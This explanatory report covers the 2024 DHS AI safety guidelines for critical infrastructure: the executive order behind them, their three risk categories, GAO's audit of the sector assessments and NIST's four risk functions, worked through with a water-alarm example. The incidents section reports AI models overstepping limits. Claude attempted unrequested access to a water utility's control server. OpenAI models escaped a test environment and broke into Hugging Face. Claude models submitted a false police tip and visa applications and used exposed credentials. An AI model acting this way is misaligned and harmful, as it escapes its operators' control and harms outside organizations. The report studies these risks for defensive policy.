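# The 2024 US Homeland Security Guidelines on AI Safety and Security for Critical Infrastructure

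## How the guidelines were ordered and written

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published "Mitigating Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk", a set of voluntary safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. These are the companies and public bodies that run power grids, water systems, banks, hospitals and other services the country depends on. The guidelines set out a method for finding and reducing the risks that AI brings to those services. SC Media's *Defending infrastructure, securing systems key to CISA's new AI guidelines* gives the document's length as 28 pages, which is short for guidance that has to serve operations as different as dams and stock exchanges.

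President Biden had ordered the guidelines six months earlier, in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. In the same order, he told officials to start making all or part of them binding. That work was due about four weeks before he left office, and President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

### Critical infrastructure and the agencies responsible for it

Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Private companies own much of it, and this is the root of the policy problem, because a company can take reasonable care of its own property and still leave others exposed to a large loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example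 of a fire at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the whole gas distribution system from collapsing, and automakers temporarily shut down production. The utility's own investigation found that it had maintained the equipment properly.

Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Each has one or two sector risk management agencies, the federal departments or agencies that deal with the sector's owners and operators day to day and lead efforts to manage its risks. The assignments below come from the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

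| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
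| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture and Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

DHS leads or shares the lead in ten sectors, where it acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Congress created CISA in 2018, and the agency also coordinates the work of the other lead agencies. Most of what it offers private owners is optional help, such as vulnerability scans, visits from security advisers and warnings about threats. Its powers to compel action are narrow. For example, it can issue binding security directives to federal agencies and subpoena internet providers to find out who owns an exposed system. CISA led the writing of the guidelines but had no general power to enforce them. *CISA plans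 service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that the agency, now smaller after staffing cuts, was reviewing its services while rebuilding.

Companies and trade associations in each sector run a sector coordinating council, which represents the industry side of this structure. For years, these councils met with the government in confidence under a legal framework that DHS ended in March 2025. In July 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CISA had established a new framework for working with industry. Two weeks later, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) still described it as a proposal.

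### The timetable in Executive Order 14110

Biden's instructions on infrastructure are in section 4.3(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register. They run in sequence.

The lead agencies and other agencies that regulate critical infrastructure had 90 days to send the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of the risks of using AI in their sectors, and had to repeat the assessment at least once a year. Biden wanted them to look in particular at how deploying AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyber attacks, and to consider remedies. Separately, the Treasury had 150 days to report on AI and cybersecurity in finance.

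The order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days from its date to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), "as appropriate", and other suitable security guidance into "relevant safety and security guidelines" for owners and operators. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, published the framework in January 2023 as a voluntary method for managing AI risk. Read literally, the order allowed DHS to amend its existing guidance, but DHS chose to write a new document covering all 16 sectors.

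The president's national security adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget then had 240 days from the guidelines' completion to coordinate work by the agencies with authority over critical infrastructure. Those agencies were to "develop and take steps for the Federal Government to mandate such guidelines", in whole or in part, "through regulatory or other appropriate action".

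Biden required officials to take steps within the 240 days toward making the guidelines mandatory, but he set no date for a finished rule. An agency that had picked out a few passages and begun drafting could fairly have claimed to be taking steps. *Government Agencies Take Aim at AI Risks* (2023), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, described the requirement more strictly, telling clients that officials had to take action within the 240 days to make the guidelines mandatory. Biden only "encouraged" the independent regulatory agencies, which the president controls less directly, to consider rules of their own. They include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, so one of the most heavily regulated kinds of infrastructure lay outside the instruction.

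Finally, the Secretary had to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board of experts from companies, universities and government, but had no deadline for doing so. The Board could only advise DHS and infrastructure operators. DHS announced its 22 members on April 26, 2024, including Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD. The guidelines have the same date, so the Board came too late to shape them.

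Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, kept a public tracker of the order and calculated its deadlines as January 28, 2024 for the first assessments, April 27 for the guidelines, and December 22 for the step toward a mandate. The guidelines are dated April 26, a day before the deadline, but the DHS (2024) news release announcing them is dated April 29, two days after it. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, counted that as on time. The gap matters only because it leaves unclear when the next period of 240 days began. That period ends on December 22 if counted from April 26, or December 25 if counted from April 29.

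Either date fell less than a month before the inauguration of a new president on January 20, 2025. Even if officials had kept to the timetable, the next administration would have done almost all of the rule-writing.

### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

An operator can ignore voluntary guidance without breaking the law. A binding rule lets a regulator demand records and punish failures to comply, but the regulator needs authority from Congress to issue one, and usually has to publish a draft and take public comments first. The president can use an executive order to direct agencies to use the authority they already have, but not to give them new authority.

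Oil and gas pipelines show how a sector can move from voluntary standards to binding rules. Congress gave the Transportation Security Administration, which is part of DHS, the power to regulate pipeline operators, but for many years the agency did not use it and worked with the companies on voluntary cybersecurity standards instead. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. The agency then issued binding directives that required pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and hand over the results of risk assessments. Biden's plan for AI would have begun the move to binding rules before a serious incident occurred.

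It also departed from long-standing practice. President Clinton's founding directive on infrastructure protection, in 1998, told agencies to avoid increasing regulation where feasible, and later administrations mostly kept to partnership with industry. There are decent reasons for partnership. Owners know their own systems best, and the Congressional Research Service says one of the main attractions for companies is the chance to talk to officials outside a regulatory setting. But it also cites a 2019 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that voluntary schemes do not guarantee a strong enough incentive to invest in resilience.

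By 2024 the Biden administration favored security requirements over a purely voluntary approach. On April 30, the day after DHS released the AI guidelines, Biden signed a memorandum on critical infrastructure that gave more weight to minimum security requirements. The White House tied this to a national cyber strategy that had recognized "the limits of a voluntary approach to risk management". Operators reading the guidelines that week had good reason to expect similar rules to become mandatory.

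The guidelines would have needed substantial rewriting before they could become binding rules, because a rule has to specify duties that an inspector can check, while guidance can stay general and let each operator adapt it to its own plant. Agencies' powers also vary widely between sectors, so the 240-day step would most likely have led to firm requirements in some sectors and continued advice in others.

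### From sector assessments to guidelines

According to Arnold & Porter, DHS was drafting advice for infrastructure companies on adopting AI before Biden signed the order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that CISA held a workshop with the lead agencies on November 6, 2023, and in December sent them a template for the assessments and a preliminary list of three risk categories: attacks carried out with the help of AI, attacks on the AI systems that infrastructure relies on, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. DHS later organized the guidelines around the same three categories.

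The lead agencies therefore had at most about eight weeks with the template. They still met the deadline, and nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure. Of the 18 industry sector coordinating councils that answered GAO's questions, 17 said their lead agency had asked for their views. The White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the assessments would be "the basis for continued federal action". GAO later found that none had fully evaluated the level of risk.

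CISA combined the 17 assessments into one analysis across all sectors, and DHS based the guidelines on it. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* lists the other contributors as the Department of Commerce, the lead agencies and the relevant independent regulators. *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the guidelines also build on a report on AI security by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

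The agencies mostly did not publish their assessments. By the end of May 2024, Stanford HAI could find only one published summary, from the Department of Energy, and GAO left the names of sectors out of its findings because the material was sensitive. The public knows what the agencies reported about AI use mainly through CISA's summary.

In that summary the agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which CISA sorted into ten categories. Four concern the running of an operation:

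- operational awareness, or getting a clearer picture of what is going on in it
- performance optimization, such as a more efficient supply chain
- automation of operations, meaning routine work like data entry and report generation
- event detection, for instance noticing an unusual heart rate

Another four concern planning and development: forecasting (such as sales projections), modeling and simulation (such as of automobile traffic), systems planning (including the design of computer networks), and research and development of new products. The last two are customer service automation, such as answering common questions or processing orders, and physical security, such as surveillance systems.

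The figure of 150 gives a rough idea of how many kinds of work AI might do in infrastructure, not a count of systems in service. When GAO checked the assessments, it accepted "potential or actual uses", and one assessment listed both current uses, such as decision support, and future ones, such as strengthening the cybersecurity of facilities. Most lead agencies also told GAO that they had found it hard to identify uses because the technology was changing fast and data from the sectors were scarce.

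CISA found that operators had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated. The most common uses involved predictive AI, which estimates or classifies something from data, rather than generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Predictive AI is broader than forecasting and includes, for example, a model that flags an abnormal heart rate. Operators used AI less where its output was more uncertain or the logic more complex, and Industrial Cyber quotes the guidelines as naming forecasting, optimization, modeling and simulation in this category. The lead agencies regarded more complex operations as a future use of AI.

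This was the situation in January 2024, and CISA expected it to change. Most of the assessments showed AI adoption rising, and the guidelines warn that easily available generative AI might change the mix of uses by the next round of assessments. DHS planned to update the document as operators gave AI harder tasks.

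## The three categories of risk and the evidence behind them

The definitions of the three risk categories barely changed between the list CISA sent the lead agencies in December 2023 and the published guidelines. CISA supplied the categories, so any evidence of how serious each risk was had to come from the agencies' responses. GAO later found little such evidence in those responses.

### Attacks using AI, attacks on AI, and failures

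The first category, attacks using AI, covers the use of AI to plan a physical or cyber attack on infrastructure, or to make one more effective or larger in scale. According to Hogan Lovells, which gives the fullest account of what DHS put in each category, this one includes cyber compromise, automated physical attacks, and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. In a cyber compromise, an attacker might use a language model to write the programs needed to get around an electric utility's office network. An automated physical attack might use a drone that steers itself into a substation. For social engineering, an attacker might clone the plant manager's voice and ask the night shift for a password.

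The second category is attacks on AI systems that infrastructure depends on. An attacker might manipulate a system's data or algorithms, for instance by adding false records to the data that trains a power company's demand-forecasting model. An evasion attack alters the model's input rather than the model itself, as when an intruder wears clothing that keeps an airport's camera system from detecting them. Interruption of service means making a system unavailable, perhaps by flooding a hospital's scheduling assistant with requests. Model inversion and extraction are forms of theft. In inversion, the attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct private data it was trained on, such as patient records. In extraction, the attacker queries a model, such as a bank's fraud detector, until they can build a copy and study it for weaknesses.

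Failures in design and implementation need no attacker. They come from mistakes in planning, building, running or maintaining an AI system:

- Brittleness: a model works in familiar conditions and breaks down outside them, like a forecast of gas demand that has only seen mild winters.
- Over-reliance and under-reliance: control room staff trust a leak detector's all-clear over their own gauges, or ignore a correct alarm because the last twenty were false.
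- Inconsistent maintenance: a water plant replaces its pumps and nobody updates the model that watches them.
- Supply-chain weakness: several banks buy the same model from one vendor, and a faulty update hits all of them on the same day.
- Statistical bias: a city trains a model to predict burst pipes on repair requests, so it overlooks the neighborhoods where people seldom call.

In *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, Reed adds autonomy and inscrutability. A system has too much autonomy if it opens a dam's gates before anyone can check the decision. A credit model is inscrutable if the bank's staff cannot explain why it turned a customer down.

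An operator can sort most cases by asking whether there is an attacker and, if so, whether the attacker is using AI or targeting it. The answers help the operator decide who should deal with the problem, since a security team can do little about a badly maintained forecasting model. But operators usually see the effects of a problem before they know its cause, so they may not be able to answer these questions at first.

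Suppose a power company buys a demand forecast from a vendor, and someone has planted false records in the vendor's training data. The company never asks where the data came from. One cold morning the forecast is far too low, and the company has not scheduled enough generation. This case belongs in the second category because an attacker targeted an AI system, and also in the third because the company had a weak supply chain and did not check it. To the company, the error would look like an honest mistake by the vendor. If the company treats it as a malfunction, it may have the model retrained on the same bad data, but if it treats it purely as an attack, it may search its own network, which the attacker never entered.

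This overlap does little harm if operators work through all three categories as a checklist. DHS did not present them as more precise than that. The guidelines caution, in a passage quoted by SecurityWeek, that "AI risks are highly contextual" and that operators should weigh the advice against their own circumstances. A checklist is less useful for deciding what to deal with first, because that requires some idea of how likely each problem is and how bad it would be.

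### GAO's audit of the sector assessments

Risk specialists combine how probable an event is and how much harm it would do into a measure called the level of risk. One simple way to calculate it is to multiply the two. A fault with a one-in-ten chance of happening in a given year and a cost of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000 a year. A fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance and a cost of $1 billion has an expected cost of $1 million a year, so it deserves attention first, although it will probably never happen. Someone who knows only the likelihood or only the harm can easily rank risks in the wrong order.

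GAO spent most of 2024 checking the 17 assessments that the lead agencies had submitted in January, and published its results on December 18. It used federal guidance to choose six activities that a sound risk assessment should include, and had experts inside and outside GAO, including some at DHS, review the choice.

| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partly |
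| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

An agency had to describe the threat, the weakness it could exploit, the likelihood and the impact to identify a risk fully. Most assessments covered everything except likelihood. Only one included likelihood, and it must have left out something else, since GAO did not mark any assessment complete on this point. The assessments were even weaker at matching remedies to risks. One described the risks of using AI to configure and run networks, and mentioned multiple strategies for keeping the networks reliable without naming them.

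The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a shortage of data, but the template that CISA sent out in 2023 explains the weaknesses best. It had sections for the method, the uses and risks of AI, and ways to reduce those risks. It did not require agencies to state how likely each risk was, what level of risk resulted, or which remedy addressed which risk, so an agency could complete every section and still fall short on three of GAO's six activities. Most agencies said they had followed DHS's guidance and template, and their assessments were weak in those three areas.

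Better answers may have been hard to give in January 2024. Agencies had few past events from which to estimate how often something happens, so a percentage would often have been a guess. GAO's definitions, which come partly from computer security, also suit some risks better than others. GAO defines likelihood as the chance that a threat can exploit a weakness. This makes sense for a break-in but is awkward for a brittle forecast that fails in a cold snap, when nobody has exploited anything. Still, an agency can rank risks as high, medium or low without a long record of incidents, and even a rough ranking would have shown DHS where the agencies thought the worst problems were.

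In August 2024, CISA sent out a new template that asked agencies to identify specific threats, weaknesses and consequences, tie remedies to particular uses of AI, and put some numbers on the risks, such as percentages or rankings. GAO judged it a clear improvement but found that it still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk. GAO recommended that DHS quickly close the remaining gaps and share the result with all the lead agencies, because CISA had planned a November workshop for the sectors it leads but had not said whether other sectors would get the same material.

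DHS agreed with the recommendation and promised further guidance by March 31, 2025. But the agencies' second round of assessments was due at the end of January, so they would have had to finish it without the missing instructions.

GAO criticized the assessments and the template. It did not audit the guidelines, which it counted among the improvements DHS had made since January 2024. But the guidelines share the weakness, because DHS based them on CISA's combined analysis of the assessments. If only one of 17 documents gives any likelihoods, combining them cannot produce a national ranking of risks. The three categories describe what can go wrong, but the assessments gave DHS no sound basis for saying which of these problems operators should expect.

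A small water utility needs outside estimates of how likely each risk is more than large utilities and banks do, because they can make their own and it probably can't. It may have money for only one project this year and have to choose between training staff to spot cloned voices and testing its leak detector. There is still a reasonable case for leaving the estimates to operators, since the chance that a model fails at a particular plant depends on the plant, and a national average might mislead more than it helped.

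### Incidents that test the categories

Operators now have more evidence than the agencies had in early 2024. In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the business network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, as part of a campaign against several Mexican government bodies. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the attack from more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious programs written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

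Claude came across a server that linked the business network to the utility's operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control equipment such as pumps and valves. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice to the water sector, the attacker had not told Claude to look for such systems, but Claude identified the server as a valuable target and tried to guess its password. The attempt failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker got into the operational technology another way.

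This attack fits almost every part of DHS's definition of an attack using AI. It also supports what the lead agencies had told CISA two years earlier, that AI would help adversaries improve methods they already had. Dragos found no new techniques in the Monterrey files. The AI used publicly known ones and cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours, for an attacker who showed no real knowledge of industrial equipment. Dragos sells security for industrial systems, so it has a commercial interest in advising operators to improve their monitoring. Its finding that AI added no new ability to attack industrial equipment is easier to trust, because it makes the threat sound smaller. But that finding applies to the models of early 2026, and models have improved a good deal since.

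Attacks on AI systems are harder to match to a real incident. The Record reports that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face is part of the AI supply chain, and an intruder there might be able to tamper with models that other organizations download. But OpenAI's models got into its servers with stolen credentials and a software flaw, much as they might have got into any company's. Those methods differ from the manipulated data and evasion that DHS listed, and Hugging Face is not a utility or a hospital.

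The case also undermines the first of the two sorting questions, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without any person having decided to do so. It could be classed as an automated cyber attack based on its method, an attack on an AI platform based on its victim, or a failure of AI design based on its cause.

A similar difficulty arises with Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. It describes Claude models taking unintended actions on other organizations' websites, including some belonging to federal, state and local agencies. The incident that drew the most attention happened on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a made-up tip there. Fortune's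 *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

Poor planning caused the false tip, and no attacker was involved. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The cause fits DHS's third category well. The definition refers to deficiencies in "an AI tool or system" that affect infrastructure operations, and does not require the operator to own the system. The effects fit less well, because the tip did not disrupt police work, and Anthropic says that all the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

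However, DHS wrote the advice that goes with the category for operators managing AI that they use or plan to use, and Reed describes an inventory of those uses as part of the groundwork. Claude would not have appeared in the Philadelphia police department's inventory, and the department could not have tested the model beforehand, corrected its instructions or switched it off.

Preparing for deliberate attacks would have given the affected organizations some protection. A police force that expects people to send it false AI-written tips will filter its forms, and the filter works equally well on false tips sent without malice. Other cases involved weaknesses that the owners could have fixed. Bot Mutiny describes a Claude model finding working access credentials in the settings file of a local government's property map, and another running commands on a university's server through a software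 flaw. An ordinary security review might have caught either weakness.

But no filter would have told the police that an AI company's test had produced the tip, because the model left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic did not discover what had happened until September 28, ten weeks later, and took at least another nine days to tell the police department, which called the delay "unacceptable". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model being tested had also sent the State Department 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and that the company contacted the State Department about them only in October. The State Department had processed none of them.

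Guidelines for infrastructure operators can do little about a delay of this kind, because the developer has the information. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who deal with AI companies, therefore put the duty on developers. It said on October 9 that they must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the group did not explain how it would enforce the requirement or what penalty a company would face for ignoring it.

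## Govern, Map, Measure, Manage: what operators are asked to do

DHS gave operators a method, taken from the AI RMF, for working out which AI risks to deal with first, something it could not do for them. The method's four parts, which NIST calls functions, are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Roughly, an organization decides who is responsible for AI risk, finds out where it uses AI and what could go wrong, tests how serious the problems are, and spends its money and staff time on the worst ones.

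### The NIST framework and DHS's version of it

NIST wrote the framework for any organization that builds, buys or uses AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the four functions into 72 short statements of what a well-run organization has in place, for example that its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. NIST says organizations can choose the statements that suit them and need not treat them as a checklist or follow a fixed order. But it expects most users to start with Govern, then move to Map, then to Measure or Manage, and to repeat the work as the system and its surroundings change.

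DHS's summary of the functions, which Industrial Cyber reproduces, concentrates on safety and security, while NIST also wants organizations to evaluate fairness, privacy and the environmental impact of training a model. DHS added its three risk categories to the Map function. Its wording is about as general as NIST's, which makes the advice hard to judge in the abstract.

A hypothetical water utility buys an AI contamination alarm that checks the water every 15 minutes, or 35,040 times a year. Contamination occurs twice a year, and for simplicity each event affects one reading. The alarm catches 95% of these events and goes off wrongly on 0.1% of clean readings.

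- False alarms: 35,038 clean readings × 0.001 = about 35 a year
- True alarms: 2 events × 0.95 = 1.9 a year
- Share of alarms that are real: 1.9 out of about 37, or roughly one in 19

Staff would get an alarm about every ten days, and nearly all would be false even with the system working properly. Contamination is so rare that even a tiny error rate on clean water produces far more false alarms than real ones.

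### Govern: who is responsible

Under Govern, an operator should put named people in charge and write a set of rules, and it can start before it has any AI. DHS tells operators to take ownership of safety and security outcomes, embrace "radical transparency" and organize themselves so that security is a top business priority. Reed connects this with "secure by design", the idea that safety and security should shape a system from the start. DHS also wants operators to have a procedure for reporting AI security threats, according to PYMNTS's *US Issues Stark Warning on AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*. NIST is more specific, asking organizations to write down who does what, train their staff, and plan how to retire an AI system safely and cope when a supplier's system fails.

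The utility would have to decide who is responsible for the alarm. The IT department may well judge the system by whether the software is running, while the water quality manager is more likely to care whether the alarms are right. The utility also needs a rule for responding to alarms, because after 18 false ones, a night operator may leave the next until morning. The rule might be that someone takes a water sample within an hour of every alarm.

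Radical transparency is harder to apply. A water utility has good reason not to publish its sensors' blind spots, because doing so would help anyone who wanted to poison the water. It can still tell its staff, vendor and regulator about false alarms and missed events, which is probably as much as DHS could reasonably expect.

### Map: what the operator uses and what could go wrong

An operator starts Map by listing every current or proposed use of AI. For each one, it records the setting, the possible attacks and failures, and any dependence on a vendor. NIST also asks for the system's purpose, its knowledge limits, the arrangements for human oversight, and the likelihood and size of each possible impact. GAO found that the lead agencies had mostly left likelihood out of their own assessments, but estimating it should be easier for an operator assessing one system in one place. After Map,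 the operator should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

At this stage, the utility can work out that only one alarm in 19 will be real. It needs two figures from the vendor and, from its own records, how often contamination occurs. That frequency matters so much that a product useful to one utility could be nearly worthless to its neighbor. If contamination occurred once a decade instead of twice a year, the product would still raise about 35 false alarms a year, but only one alarm in 370 would be real.

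The utility would also record that the model runs on the vendor's servers, so an internet failure would leave the utility without an alarm. It would also note that an attacker could set off false alarms for weeks until the staff stopped responding.

Whether to go ahead depends mostly on what the alarm does. If it automatically closes a valve, the utility will cut off its customers about 35 times a year when nothing is wrong. If it sends a technician out to take a sample, a false alarm wastes a few hours' work, and one real alarm in 19 may be enough to justify the system.

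### Measure: whether the system works here

In Measure, DHS asks operators to find "repeatable methods and metrics" for the risks they identified in Map. Reed says operators can develop tests that suit their own circumstances. They should keep the results on file and continue testing for errors and security weaknesses after the system is running. NIST recommends starting with the most significant risks, testing in conditions close to actual use, involving people who did not build the system, and documenting any risk the organization cannot measure.

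The utility should be wary of the vendor's headline accuracy figure. The vendor could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy, because the alarm is wrong on only about 35 of its 35,040 readings. But a broken alarm that never went off would be wrong only twice a year and score 99.99%. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) advises looking at false positives and false negatives, and using test data that represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

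The utility's own tests would produce too few events to measure the alarm's accuracy precisely. A 30-day trial gives 2,880 readings and should produce about three false alarms, but by luck the utility might see none, or six. Detection is harder to measure, because at two real events a year it would take ten years to collect 20. The utility would have to simulate contamination instead. If the alarm caught 19 of 20 simulated events, its measured detection rate would be 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

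The utility also needs a baseline to compare the alarm with. NIST points out that judging an AI system that replaces or assists people requires knowing how well people do the job themselves. If the utility's routine laboratory samples take three days to reveal contamination, even an alarm that often goes off falsely could be a large improvement.

This function requires the most from a small operator, and outside help is still incomplete. NIST warned in 2023 that experts did not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and that laboratory results might not hold in real use. In October 2026, NIST was still taking public comments on a draft framework for evaluating AI systems.

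### Manage: what to do about it

By this stage the operator has a list of risks and some test results. DHS tells it to set priorities, put controls in place and maintain them. NIST suggests ranking risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available, then reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting each one. It also asks organizations to consider alternatives that do not use AI, and to be able to override or switch off a system that does not work as intended. The operator should end up with a plan covering its priorities, continued monitoring and its response to incidents.

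The lead agencies had already suggested some controls to CISA. According to Industrial Cyber, these included checks on datasets and models, human oversight of automated processes, policies on AI use, and ordinary measures such as staff training and incident planning.

The utility might decide to respond only when two readings in a row raise an alarm. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from 35 a year to about one every 29 years. But the warning would come 15 minutes later, and the detection rate would fall to about 90% even for contamination that lasted long enough to show up twice, so the utility would miss one event every five years instead of one every ten. The errors probably aren't independent. A dirty sensor tends to give one bad reading after another, which means many of the false alarms would remain. The utility could find out how many only by testing its own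 equipment.

Alternatively, it could buy a second kind of sensor to confirm each alarm, or accept the false alarms and send a technician out about 37 times a year. Whichever it chooses, it should keep taking laboratory samples, because the alarm will miss some events.

DHS leaves these choices to the utility. NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which is how much risk an organization is prepared to bear. Where a law or sector standard sets a limit, NIST tells organizations to follow it. Otherwise the utility has to decide whether one real alarm in 19 is good enough, and whether fewer false alarms are worth a missed event. Two utilities could work carefully through all four functions and still reach opposite decisions about installing the alarm.

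### Sharing duties with AI vendors

Few water utilities would build such a system themselves. DHS recognized that operators often do not develop their own AI, but said they may still bear some responsibility for deploying, running, maintaining and retiring it. Some of the advice also applies to vendors, according to a passage from the guidelines quoted in Duo's *DHS Releases AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*. Operators should find out where they depend on vendors and "work to share and delineate mitigation responsibilities accordingly".

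The invented utility and its vendor might divide the work like this:

| Task | Vendor | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Hands over its test results and describes the water it used | Repeats the tests on its own water |
| Model updates | Gives notice before changing the model | Reruns its tests before relying on the new version |
| Security | Reports and fixes flaws in the software | Installs the fixes and controls access to the sensors |
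| A missed contamination event | Supplies the system's records and looks for the cause | Protects customers and tells the vendor what happened |

The utility can do little of its share if the vendor refuses to do the rest. NIST warns that a developer may measure risk differently from the organization using its system, and may not disclose how. The guidelines are voluntary for both sides, so the utility has to rely mainly on its contract to get the vendor to cooperate. A large bank can make disclosure a condition of sale, but a utility serving a few thousand homes may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

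In November 2024, DHS published a separate framework that said more about developers' duties. According to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), it recommended that developers test their models for failures and vulnerabilities and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. The division of duties remains unsettled. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

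### Reception by practitioners and researchers

Security specialists mostly welcomed the guidelines and asked for more detail. Tim Rawlins, a director at the security consultancy NCC Group, told SC Media that they were "an excellent step" toward advising organizations with very sensitive systems. Joseph Thacker, principal AI engineer at the software security company AppOmni, found the strategic advice useful but said operators would need "concrete technical guidance", including reference architectures (standard designs showing how the parts of a system fit together), configuration checklists and code samples. PYMNTS also reports that some experts thought the guidelines did not go far enough, but it quotes only one on this point, Asaf Kochan of the security company Sentra. He called for more collaboration and advised infrastructure businesses to adopt comprehensive security products of the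 kind Sentra sells.

Thacker's request is the most useful of these criticisms. A reference architecture could show the water utility how to let the AI read its sensors without controlling the valves, and a checklist could remind the utility to ask for the false-alarm rate.

DHS had answered this point in advance by cautioning that AI risks depend on context. It also noted that some sectors had already developed their own guidelines and might refine them. Context is a good reason not to set a single acceptable false-alarm rate, as the two utilities with different contamination records show, but a weaker reason to stay general about method. The calculation is the same everywhere, so one worked example would help any operator with an alarm. NIST began work on a more specific profile for infrastructure in April 2026, and in *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) asked operators where they lacked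 practical guidance.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted the fullest outside discussion in June 2024, at a workshop funded by Microsoft. Participants came from government, research, industry and five infrastructure sectors, including water. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) directly criticize the DHS guidelines only once, because DHS counted more than 150 uses of AI without specifying them. They had to search other sources for examples, and those sources showed no current or near-term use of AI in water utilities' operational technology or ordinary IT systems.

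Their other criticisms concern AI guidance in general, though several also apply to the guidelines. Participants described many overlapping frameworks on AI, cybersecurity and privacy, with little advice on which recommendations to put first. Even well-resourced organizations could find the combined list burdensome. DHS may have made this slightly worse by adding another document, although it spared operators some trouble by reusing NIST's functions instead of inventing its own.

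Crichton and colleagues also point out that the AI RMF has no "protect" function. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks each have one, which covers recommended safeguards. DHS kept the AI RMF's structure, so its guidelines have the same gap, though an operator can put safeguards under Manage. NIST has since started to fill the gap with its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft that arranges advice on AI security under the headings of the cybersecurity framework. The project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a presidential order of September 2026 required NIST to use.

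Deciding who owns AI risk was also a problem. One participant called the risk a "hot potato" that senior executives passed to one another, because it overlaps the jobs of the heads of security, technology and data. The most common solution was to share the responsibility or add it to an existing officer's job. DHS's instruction to take ownership is sound, but choosing the owner is difficult. For small local providers, Crichton and colleagues suggest an existing officer or a particular board member.

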